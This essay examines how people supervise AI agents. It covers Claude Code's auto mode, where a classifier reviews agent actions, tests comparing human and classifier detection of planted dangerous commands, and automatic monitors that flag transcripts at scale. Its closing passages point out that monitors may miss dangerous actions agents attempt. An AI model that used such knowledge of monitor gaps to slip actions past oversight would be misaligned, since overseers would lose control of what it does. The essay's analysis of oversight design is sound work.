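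Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test how many planted dangerous commands 1,053 people would catch, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, la modalità auto ora è predefinita su Pro e Max*. They caught 13.6 percent, and the share fell as a session went on. An automatic classifier, a second AI model that checks each action, stopped 89 percent.

The decline during a session resembles the one Mackworth measured with his clock, but it could come from growing trust in the agent as well as from tiredness. The people compared with the classifier had to judge a long run of requests, so the comparison can't show how people would do if they saw only the few commands that the classifier found doubtful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the figures to justify a change to its product.

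On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). A classifier now reviews the agent's actions instead of the user, who can switch back to manual approval. TecnoAndroid reports that the agent goes back to asking the user if the classifier stops three commands in a row or twenty in a session. On the scale of user roles, this moves the user towards the approver's role as Feng and colleagues intended it, with rare requests about things that matter.

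In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have stopped judging each step and started watching for trouble, but an interruption can also mean that the user changed their mind.

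Nearly all this evidence concerns one company's product and people who write software. Programmers can often test an agent's work, whereas a traveller might not discover a booking mistake until they reach the airport. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions get through in ordinary use or how much harm they do, so they offer no equivalent of the crash rates per mile used to judge driverless taxis. They also don't compare approval with a veto on the same task, which would be the most useful evidence for a designer choosing between the two.

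### Where the comparison with driving fails

People often explain AI agents using the driving levels. Conffab's *The 5 levels of AI agent autonomy* (2025) reposts a chart that compares the six driving levels with six levels for software development agents, with the comment that the framework works "surprisingly well". Both cases share the problem of a person supervising a machine that is usually right. But the driving scale was built around one task, with a fixed list of duties and a person in the driving seat, and much of the danger in its middle levels depends on those conditions.

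An AI agent's authority to act should depend partly on whether someone can reverse the action, a factor the driving scale doesn't include. Nobody can undo a crash, but a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, and a traveller can cancel a refundable room. When an action is reversible, it may be safe to let the agent act and have a person check the results afterwards, since they are easier to judge than a request. Other actions can't be reversed, such as sending an email or leaking a password.

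AI agents also usually have looser deadlines for handing over control. A Level 3 car on a motorway must allow for a driver who may need ten seconds to take over, and it keeps moving in the meantime. An agent that reaches its limit can save its work and wait until morning. This removes most of the difficulty of the handover, because the user has time to read what the agent has done. But fares can expire during the wait, and a user who returns after eight hours to a log of 400 steps may understand the situation no better than a driver who has just looked up from a phone.

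Supervising AI agents is harder than watching a single car, as a driver does, because there are so many agents. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. If people spent five seconds on each decision, reviewing a billion would take 1.4 million hours, or a month's work for about 8,700 people. So an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Other software reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50.

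Those 50 cases make up nearly all the human involvement in this layer of oversight, and the value of that involvement depends on whether the software picks the right ones. The low rate of blocked actions doesn't establish whether it does, because the agents may seldom try anything dangerous or the monitor may miss much of what they try.

Agents' results also need checking. Human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If each agent's hourly output takes six minutes to review, one person can keep up with at most ten agents. With twenty, that person must either let the work pile up or read only half of it. An agent's level could be the same whether its supervisor has one agent or twenty.
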